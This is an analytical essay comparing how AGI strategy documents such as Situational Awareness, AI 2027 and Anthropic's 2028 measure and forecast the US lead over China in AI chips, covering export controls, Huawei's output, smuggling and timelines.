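# How AGI strategy scenarios treat the US–China lead in AI chips

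## Which documents are compared, and what is a hardware lead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at human level. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. They train and run their models on specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called compute. American firms design most of the best chips, firms in allied countries manufacture them, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The hardware lead is the American advantage over China in the quantity and quality of AI chips.

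Since 2024, several widely read documents have described how the United States and China might reach AGI or go beyond it to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Each document assumes something about the hardware lead, and their advice ranges from a national AGI project to mutual threats of sabotage. They are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some compare the price of chips, some the share of the world's chips held by one project, and some the number of months between the two countries' best models.

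### The documents

The oldest document is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays published that June. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He addresses the essays to readers who, in his view, have not noticed what is coming. He argues that superintelligence will bring decisive military superiority, that China can still compete for it, and that the United States must win.

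A policy proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), followed in March 2025. It is written for governments and borrows heavily from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. The paper's best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper also calls for compute security, which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from unauthorised users.

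Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a story with dated events, written for a general audience, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors present the story as a forecast. In a footnote reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation and say they hope that none of it happens. Lifland made a more modest claim in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it is, and that a specific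 hypothesis can be worth stating even when it is unlikely.

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is advocacy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks American policymakers to tighten the rules on chips and to stop Chinese firms from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones). The paper's two scenarios differ in what Washington decides in 2026, and Anthropic assigns neither a probability. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that these measures would hold back, and its own models are among those it wants to protect. That commercial stake is a reason to check its figures against outside estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

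RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, has published several exploratory studies for policymakers and analysts. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight futures, which they revised after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a crisis game in which participants advise the US president after learning of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds an economic model of when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself.

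The newest document is *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In it, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. He uses what he calls "informed speculation" to help policymakers think through the rivalry that would follow.

Later evidence affects these documents differently because they make different kinds of claims. If China has half the compute in 2027 that *AI 2027* projected, that forecast will have been wrong. The same shortfall would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on China being a serious competitor. It would have little effect on RAND's eight futures, because Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their consequences and say they did not look for the most probable ones.

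The documents also differ in what they mean by AGI. Pavel and colleagues require a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while CNAS requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic uses the term "transformative AI" and describes a "country of geniuses in a data center". *AI 2027* uses a series of milestones that starts with a superhuman coder. A country could reach one of these thresholds well before another, so a claim about who reaches AGI first should include its author's definition.

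### The supply chain and the export controls

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat tension over the island as a danger to the whole supply. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of fast, stacked memory chips from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Dean (2025) expected packaging and HBM to limit world output until 2027, and ordinary manufacturing capacity to be plentiful, in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. China has a parallel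 chain, in which Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, but SMIC has no EUV machines and China struggles to make HBM in quantity.

The export controls apply to several links of this chain. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it widened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the original limits, and in December 2024 it added HBM. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, though the Dutch government had already been withholding the licence ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China. As Anthropic points out, the American rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company may use a foreign data centre to rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy. In 2026 the Trump administration partly loosened the rules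 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a decision that analysts in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) criticise.

### Five measures of a lead

Because chips differ so much in power, Dean counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. He measures this by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a figure from the American export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. Dean uses 15,800, so a chip with a TPP of 7,900 counts as half an H100e. He leaves out chips much weaker than a quarter of an H100.

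TPP is a better measure of a chip's performance in training models than in running them, which often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead when he estimates how many copies of an AI system a company could run. Memory is a particular weakness of Chinese chipmaking, so a count in H100e may overstate how useful Chinese chips are for running models.

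**The stock of chips already installed** is the most obvious measure of a lead, and it shows what a country can do now. But it is hard to decide which chips to count as China's. Chinese firms use chips in Malaysia and Singapore that belong to others, and sales figures omit smuggled chips. Dean estimates how much compute China uses by adding the holdings of its four largest technology companies to about half of what he assigns to the "rest of the world". An analyst who counts only chips on Chinese soil, or only legal purchases, will report a larger American lead.

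**Yearly production** indicates how the stock will change, and in a fast-growing industry, recent production soon makes up most of the stock. Dean expects average chip efficiency to rise 1.35-fold a year and the quantity of chips 1.65-fold, so output in H100e would slightly more than double each year. In his forecast, the world makes 60 million H100e in 2027 and ends the year with 100 million installed, so three-fifths of the total would be less than a year old. At that rate, a country that held most of the existing stock could lose most of its lead in a year or two if it fell behind in production. The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to limit yearly production, whereas the controls on finished chips are meant to limit the stock.

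*Situational Awareness* puts **cost per unit of performance** first, comparing a Huawei chip with its Nvidia counterpart on performance per dollar. A larger budget can close this gap if factories can make enough chips. If Chinese chips cost twice as much per H100e, twice the budget buys the same compute. Aschenbrenner concedes that how many chips China could produce is a critical open question, so a small cost gap does not by itself show that China could match US compute. Costs also vary a lot within one country. Dean estimates that Microsoft spent about $39,000 on servers for each H100e it added in 2024 and Google about $22,000, because Google designs its own chips and Microsoft bought almost entirely from Nvidia.

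**The compute of the leading project** is what the best-equipped company or state effort in each country can devote to advanced AI. It depends on how a country divides its chips as well as on how many it has, so two countries' leading projects can have similar compute even when their national totals differ widely. In an invented example, Country A has 10 million H100e and Country B has 2 million. Four companies in A are trying to build AGI. The largest has 1.5 million H100e and the other three have 1.2 million each. The remaining 4.9 million are used for ordinary work, such as recommending videos and serving cloud customers. B's government has put 1.4 million into a single project.

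| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock (H100e) | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| Share held by the leading project | 15% | 70% | |
| Compute of the leading project (H100e) | 1.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.07 to 1 |

Both ratios are correct, and a strategist who quoted only one would mislead. *AI 2027* describes a case much like this one, in which China sends its new chips to a single huge site that ends up with about as much compute as one top American laboratory.

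Centralisation means bringing compute from many companies under one project, and a country can do it only once. B has only 0.6 million H100e left to add this way. If A merged its four AGI companies, the merged project would have 5.1 million, and the ratio between the leading projects would rise to about 3.6 to 1 without any new chips. A's larger stock is therefore a reserve that helps only if A is able and willing to pool it.

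Of the two ratios, the one for the leading project is the better guide to who first trains a given system. The national total becomes important again once such systems exist, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

**Months of capability lead** measures results instead of inputs. If China's best model today matches what America's best model could do eight months ago, the lead is eight months. The lead is easy to understand but hard to measure, because it depends on the tests used and outsiders can compare only released models. *AI 2027* estimates that the public is already months behind what the laboratories have internally.

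The amount of progress made in a month also varies. At one stage of *AI 2027*, AI systems make research 25 times faster than humans could alone, so a two-month lead would represent 50 months of human work. Aschenbrenner expects a similar acceleration, and so he writes that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead might decide whether there is time to make the technology safe.

The hardware lead and the capability lead can change separately. A hardware lead tends to increase a capability lead over time, because more chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. But a thief who copies a set of model weights can erase a capability lead in a day without changing the hardware lead. Sytsma's model treats the gaps in technology, hardware and how widely each side uses AI as separate quantities that affect one another.

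## How large is the lead in each document?

The documents' figures for the American lead range from about two to one to fifty to one, mostly because they measure different things. Aschenbrenner finds that Chinese chips cost two or three times as much as American chips for the same performance. *AI 2027* assumes that the United States has five times China's compute, but that the leading American project has at most twice as much as the leading Chinese one. Anthropic compares yearly chip output, with Nvidia producing 25 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for deterrence without relying on any figure for the lead, and the RAND and CNAS studies treat its size as uncertain.

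### Chip prices in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner supports his claim that China can compete on chips by comparing prices in the footnotes to *Situational Awareness*. He prices Huawei's Ascend 910B at 120,000 yuan, or about $17,000, and rates it as roughly equal to Nvidia's older A100. He takes an H100 to be about three times as powerful as an A100 and to sell for $20,000 to $25,000. One A100's worth of performance therefore costs roughly $6,700 to $8,300 with H100s and $17,000 with 910Bs. The Chinese price is about 2 to 2.5 times as high, which Aschenbrenner rounds to "2-3x".

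In another footnote, Aschenbrenner argues that even a large difference in manufacturing cost would matter little to someone building a data centre, because Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make. He puts the cost of fabricating the processor at under 5% of the price, and the whole manufacturing cost, including memory and packaging, at under 20%. Chips make up only 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. If a data centre costs $100 million and $55 million goes on chips, manufacturing them accounts for at most $11 million. If that tripled to $33 million, the data centre would cost $122 million, or 22% more.

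He adds that China could probably use chips that were ten times as expensive without hugely increasing the cost of its data centres. This holds if only the cost of fabricating the processor rises tenfold, which would add about a quarter to the cost of a data centre. If memory and packaging costs also rose tenfold, the total would roughly double.

The calculation also assumes that the seller adds the same dollar margin as Nvidia. A Chinese chipmaker that charged the same percentage margin would triple its price, and the data centre would cost $210 million. The Chinese state could presumably prevent that. It would have more trouble avoiding the extra power and networking that weaker chips require, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

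His estimate of the price gap has proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and computing, compared the companies' 2026 chips, assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times the performance per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Aschenbrenner thought there was a reasonable chance that China could make such chips in large numbers within a few years. Two years later, Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

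The 910B may also have been poor evidence of what Chinese factories could do. Aschenbrenner believed that SMIC made it. But McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, and that most or even all of the 910B and 910C processors may have come from Taiwan. The chips also used foreign memory. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that Huawei still used Western HBM, and wondered why the United States had not controlled its export. The United States did so six months later, and Epoch now considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's output.

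Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and he thought China was better at both. He gave the United States a much larger lead in algorithms than in hardware, and said the algorithms might be worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger within a few years. But he expected China to steal them unless the laboratories improved their security. His small estimate of the hardware lead therefore matters a great deal to his argument, because spies could not copy that part of the lead.

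### From countries to projects in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, broke this total down by country in a follow-up post for readers who thought it had underrated China. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, which would give the United States about 75 million H100e and China 15 million.

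The post gives two reasons for expecting the five-to-one ratio to last. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together these imply that American companies were adding roughly six times as much compute each year, which is close to the existing ratio.

The leading projects are much closer in size, however. In the scenario, American compute remains split among competing companies, the largest of which has 15–20% of the world total. China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and soon has most of them in one national effort. The sources give four different figures for China's share, and each measures something different.

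| China's share of world AI compute | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | All of China's advanced AI chips, 2024 to 2027 | AI Futures Project |
| 13% | All the compute that China uses at the end of 2027 | Dean |
| 12% | The nine-tenths of that 13% that goes to AGI development | Dean |
| 10% | The part of the 15% that China pools in its national project | AI Futures Project |

The gap between 15% and 13% is small, given how rough both estimates are. Choosing between 12% and 10% means judging how thoroughly China can centralise its compute. Dean has China devoting 90% of its compute to AGI, while the post has it pooling two-thirds. But the post also says that China centralises "almost all" of its compute, which is not quite consistent with two-thirds and fits Dean's figure better.

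On these numbers, the leading American project has 15–20 million H100e at the end of 2027 and the Chinese project has 10–12 million. The ratio is between 1.25 and 2, far below five, because the American project uses only a fifth to a quarter of its country's compute while the Chinese project uses most of China's. Dean projects that American compute will be divided among several companies, with OpenAI holding 20% of the world total, Google's AGI work 16% and xAI 12%, so China's entire national effort would only match xAI.

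Most of the Chinese project's strength comes from reassigning chips to it. Dean estimates that in late 2024 only about a fifth of China's compute, or 3% of the world's, went to AGI development, split among several companies. (Elsewhere in the same supplement he gives these figures as 40% and 2%, which cannot both be right.) China's total share barely changes in his forecast, but its AGI effort grows from 3% of world compute to 12%. The AI Futures Project assumes that China pools its compute quickly, that American compute stays divided, and that the export controls are weakly enforced. It calls these assumptions conservative because relaxing any of them would widen the American lead.

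The scenario puts China three to six months behind through 2028. The post gives no formula for converting a compute ratio into months, but Dean's figures allow a rough check. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the Chinese project's compute grows at the same rate, it reaches the American leader's present level in about two months when the ratio is 1.25 and about seven months when it is 2. The scenario's three to six months fall within that range. At that growth rate, the national ratio of five to one would correspond to about 16 months.

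This check assumes that two projects with equal compute would build equally good models. Critics of *AI 2027* doubted that, citing China's engineers and DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had impressed American researchers with its low cost. The AI Futures Project replied that algorithmic ideas spread quickly because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors learn a lot from using one another's models. It said this is why all the big companies are within about a year of each other.

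It also argued that adding researchers helps less than expected, because they need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, having 1,000 times as many top-quality researchers makes progress only 25 times faster. If that is right, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would do little to offset a shortage of chips. But this result is an extrapolation, since no laboratory has ever had 1,000 times as many researchers with the same number of chips.

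### Huawei's output in Anthropic's paper

Anthropic claims that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps. The percentages come from McGuire, who multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by the chips' TPP, the measure of processing performance that Dean also uses. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027, while Huawei would make two million and then four million.

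Huawei's share falls even though it doubles its production, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculates that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's roadmap showed that its 2026 chips would have a lower TPP than the 910C it was already selling. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

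Anthropic does not mention that the 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's high case for Huawei, which he produced by doubling his median assumptions and described as very aggressive. His median case, in which Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027, would support Anthropic's argument more strongly.

McGuire also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is correct if the increase starts from Huawei's production in 2025, which fits his wording, "between now and 2027". A hundred times the 800,000 chips of his high case for 2025 is 80 million, which is 20 times his 2027 forecast of four million and about 40% of Nvidia's compute. From the median figure of 400,000 chips, the result would be about 20%. The claim does not hold for a hundredfold increase over the 2027 forecast, which is already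 2% of Nvidia's compute and would become 200%. A reader who applied the claim to that forecast would infer a lead of more than 200 to 1, when McGuire's high case gives 50 to 1.

Epoch AI used a different method and got nearly the same ratio for 2026. It estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory, counting Chinese supplies, stockpiles of foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. Its estimate was 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100e for Nvidia. Huawei's total in H100e is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Epoch also estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025. McGuire had treated that number as far above any public estimate, so his median case was probably too low, but his high case agrees well with Epoch's central estimate.

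After 2026, the size of the lead depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch expects Huawei to exhaust its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it could get at home in 2028, the figure would still be about 11%.

Estimates of Huawei's volume vary more than these two sources suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January 2026 rule could permit sales of up to one million Nvidia H200s to China. Those would provide about four times as much compute as the chips China could make that year. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so this implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100e, less than a third of what Epoch expects from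 Huawei alone.

IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced compute as China in 2026. The estimate depends on which of two methods is used to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which run faster when they calculate with lower-precision numbers. The lower end is close to the 25-to-1 ratio that Anthropic's figure implies.

Comparing Nvidia's output with Huawei's still does not fully measure the compute each country has. Including other chipmakers would increase the American advantage. McGuire estimates that Google's own chips added 34% to Nvidia's compute in 2025, whereas Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might add 12% to Huawei's. The advantage would shrink if purchases were counted, because China can buy chips that it cannot make. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026, about 9%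 of the compute it produces that year. China's new supply would rise from 4% of Nvidia's output to 13%, and Nvidia would have 91% left for everyone else. A single licensing decision would therefore reduce the ratio from about 25:1 to 7:1.

Anthropic's other figure may be an attempt at this broader comparison. Anthropic writes that, if Washington tightens its restrictions, America will have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It attributes this only to "one study", and gives neither a year nor a method of counting. The phrase "access to" suggests that the study includes chips Chinese companies buy or rent, which would explain why the ratio is less than half as large as the one between Nvidia and Huawei. The number is plausible but less well supported than McGuire's, whose assumptions are published.

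### China's share in later data

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides data for checking the five-to-one ratio in *AI 2027*. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Even without counting other American owners, the American lead in ownership was roughly 14 to 1.

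Epoch's 5% is a third of the share that the AI Futures Project gave China, but Epoch counts fewer chips. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which Dean tried to include. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips would account for about a third of China's compute, and counting them would raise the 5% to 7% or 8%.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, of where chips went regardless of who owns them. It reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a lead of about seven to one. IFP's figure for the American share is similar, at roughly 75% in March 2026.

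The measured lead depends on the unit as much as on the coverage. The AI scenario *Europe 2031* has its own compute forecast, which measures compute by data centres' electricity use. Using Epoch's ownership data, it puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts, compared with about 5% in H100e. Both figures describe the same chips, but Chinese hardware needs more electricity per calculation, so China's share looks larger in gigawatts. The two percentages imply that China's chips use about two and a half times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world's.

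| What is counted | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025, in H100e | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same ownership data, in gigawatts | 11.5% | *Europe 2031* |
| AI compute that ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute used by China, 2027 forecast | about 13% | Dean |

*Europe 2031* forecasts that China's share, measured in electricity, will rise to about 15% by 2031, with slightly under 70% for the United States, based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The *AI 2027* follow-up post gives the same figure for China but does not measure it in electricity. If Chinese chips remained as inefficient as they are now, 15% of the power would yield only about 7% of the H100e. Gigawatts suit the main purpose of *Europe 2031*, which is to compare Europe with the United States, because data centres in both use much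 the same hardware, but they are a poor measure of the American lead over China.

The rest of Dean's forecast has been more accurate than his estimate for China. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the total had passed 15 million, and Epoch AI's later figures for Google imply about 20 million. Dean expected chipmakers worldwide to produce 25 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. Epoch also finds that the total compute of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean assumed. The world has built at least as much compute as *AI 2027* projected, but a smaller share seems to have gone to China.

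A lower Chinese share would widen the gap between the leading American and Chinese projects. If China has 10% of world compute and pools two-thirds to nine-tenths of it in one project, that project has 7–9% of the world total. An American leader with 15–20% would then have about 1.7 to 3 times as much, compared with 1.25 to 2 times in the original forecast. At Dean's growth rate, the wider gap equals a lead of roughly five to eleven months.

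The American side of this calculation is harder to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its figures measure who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent theirs. Google's 25% includes compute that it rents to Anthropic and others, so it does not represent the compute of a single project.

The calculation also favours China, because it assumes the pooling that *AI 2027* predicted. The sites that Epoch has examined do not suggest that China is close to parity. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is only one part of China's capacity, but it is far smaller than the single huge site that *AI 2027* predicted.

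### The gap in months

Estimates of the capability lead have changed much less than estimates of the hardware lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed to match GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. *AI 2027* expected a gap of three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead, and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months if the United States tightens its controls and only a few months if it does not.

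A gap of several months is surprisingly small for a hardware lead of this size. At the growth rate Dean expects, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about 19 months behind if only chips mattered, and one with an eleventh would be about two years behind. Centralisation could explain a small gap only if China has actually pooled its chips. Comparisons of released models may also understate the gap.

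Anthropic offers another explanation, which is that Chinese laboratories keep up by distilling American models and by using American chips that they have smuggled in or rented abroad. If this accounts for the whole discrepancy, closing those routes should make the capability lead grow towards the size of the hardware lead. A lead of 12 to 24 months is about what one would expect from the compute ratios.

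The lead may not grow so much if ideas spread the way the AI Futures Project describes. Even if the chip rules were perfectly enforced, published papers and researchers who change employers would continue to carry American methods to China. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find improvements faster, but an improvement adds to the lead only until the other side has it. Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months therefore depends on how quickly American discoveries reach Chinese laboratories, which can't be determined from the chip counts or the roadmaps.

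## How long are export controls expected to preserve the lead?

A lead in chips helps the United States reach AGI first only if the lead lasts until AGI arrives. How long it lasts depends on China's chipmakers and on how strictly the United States and its allies enforce the export controls. *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and Anthropic's *2028* make different assumptions about both. All three expect AGI within a few years, and their claims about the controls depend heavily on that expectation.

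### Three views of the controls

Aschenbrenner praises the export controls but does not expect them to keep China out of the competition. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, which he thinks is good enough to compete. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean more densely packed transistors. Nvidia used a 7-nanometre process for the A100, the H100's predecessor. On this view, the controls make compute more expensive for China but do not prevent China from getting it.

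The AI Futures Project forecasts that China's share will stay stable through 2027, even with poor enforcement of export controls, continued smuggling and growing production in China. American companies were buying chips so quickly that China would need all of that growth just to keep its share.

The group's forecast after 2027 depends heavily on enforcement. If US enforcement stays mediocre, China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Enforcing the rules strictly and extending them to key equipment and components could delay that to the late 2030s. The group expects weak enforcement to leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing in 2030, and strict enforcement to give it a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

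In Anthropic's two scenarios, how long the lead lasts depends on US policy. If Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls, China's chipmakers remain years behind, partly because they cannot get advanced machines or have their existing ones serviced, and well-funded enforcement makes smuggling and offshore computing difficult. China then has no equivalent of a major 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. If Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules, Chinese companies meet domestic demand with American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented, which allows Huawei and Alibaba to build data centres abroad with older Chinese hardware.

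China's own chip production is weak in both of Anthropic's scenarios. The scenarios differ in China's access to American chips and models, which the US government could change within two years. It could have much less effect on the capacity of Chinese factories in that time. Anthropic gives no date by which China might no longer need American chips.

### When could China make enough chips of its own?

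The main obstacle is lithography. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with about 90% of TSMC's. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at least one generation behind in hardware, and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, unless the controls eroded or Beijing solved several hard problems in record time.

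More recent work by Epoch AI supports that view. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would limit SMIC to the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process for the rest of this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

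Aschenbrenner was right that a 7-nanometre process can produce useful AI chips, but they take more material to make. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips, needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of a comparable Nvidia system. The Huawei system used Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, and the group thought Chinese parts might make it even less efficient.

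China is making some progress on lithography machines. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that SMIC had begun testing the first Chinese immersion DUV machine. He also cited a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but he thought commercial use was probably years away.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) should become a smaller obstacle sooner. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up from the 880,000 it expects in 2026. This fits the AI Futures Project's forecast of significant Chinese production in the early 2030s.

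Even so, it might not narrow the gap. Huawei's output would have to double every year to reach that level, and Epoch expects Nvidia's to do the same until at least 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace until 2030, Huawei would make only 3–4% as much compute as Nvidia, about the same share as in 2026. For the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, as the AI Futures Project warned, Nvidia's growth would have to slow sharply or China would have to obtain far more compute from abroad.

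Some analysts expect China to catch up much earlier. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which rose almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025, to $4.7 billion. But revenue is not a reliable measure of what Chinese factories can make. Futurum lists both SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC as makers of the processor in Huawei's 910C, so some of the growth came from Taiwanese production.

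| Source | What China achieves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Independence in AI processors | 2027–2028 |
| Epoch AI | Its own advanced lithography machines | After 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, mediocre enforcement | Significant numbers of home-made chips | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, strict enforcement | Significant numbers of home-made chips | Late 2030s |

### Why the date of AGI matters

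*AI 2027* places its intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, in 2027 and 2028. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up then, with chips that are expensive and behind the best. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s. It also thinks the United States can probably find enough power for the chips it will have by 2028, but that China's greater ability to build power stations would matter more later.

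The same controls can produce a decisive lead or a fading one, depending on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the controls will have worked as long as China does not yet have a large advanced chip industry. An arrival in 2035 would require them to hold back China's determined industrial programme for another seven years, and even the AI Futures Project's optimistic case has China close to independence in chipmaking by then.

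The expected date of AGI also affects which controls matter most. If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, the chips installed by the end of 2025 would make up about a thousandth of the stock ten years later. A chip smuggled in 2025 could help China train a model in 2028, but it would hardly matter in 2035. A lithography machine, however, produces new chips every year for as long as someone maintains it. A government should therefore worry most about finished chips, including rented ones, if it expects AGI by 2028, and more about chipmaking equipment if it expects AGI in 2035.

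Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 in both of its scenarios, so neither describes what would happen to the lead if progress were slower and the controls had to last into the 2030s.

### Smuggled chips

In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up a third of China's total compute at the median, about a fifth at the low end, and more than half at the high end.

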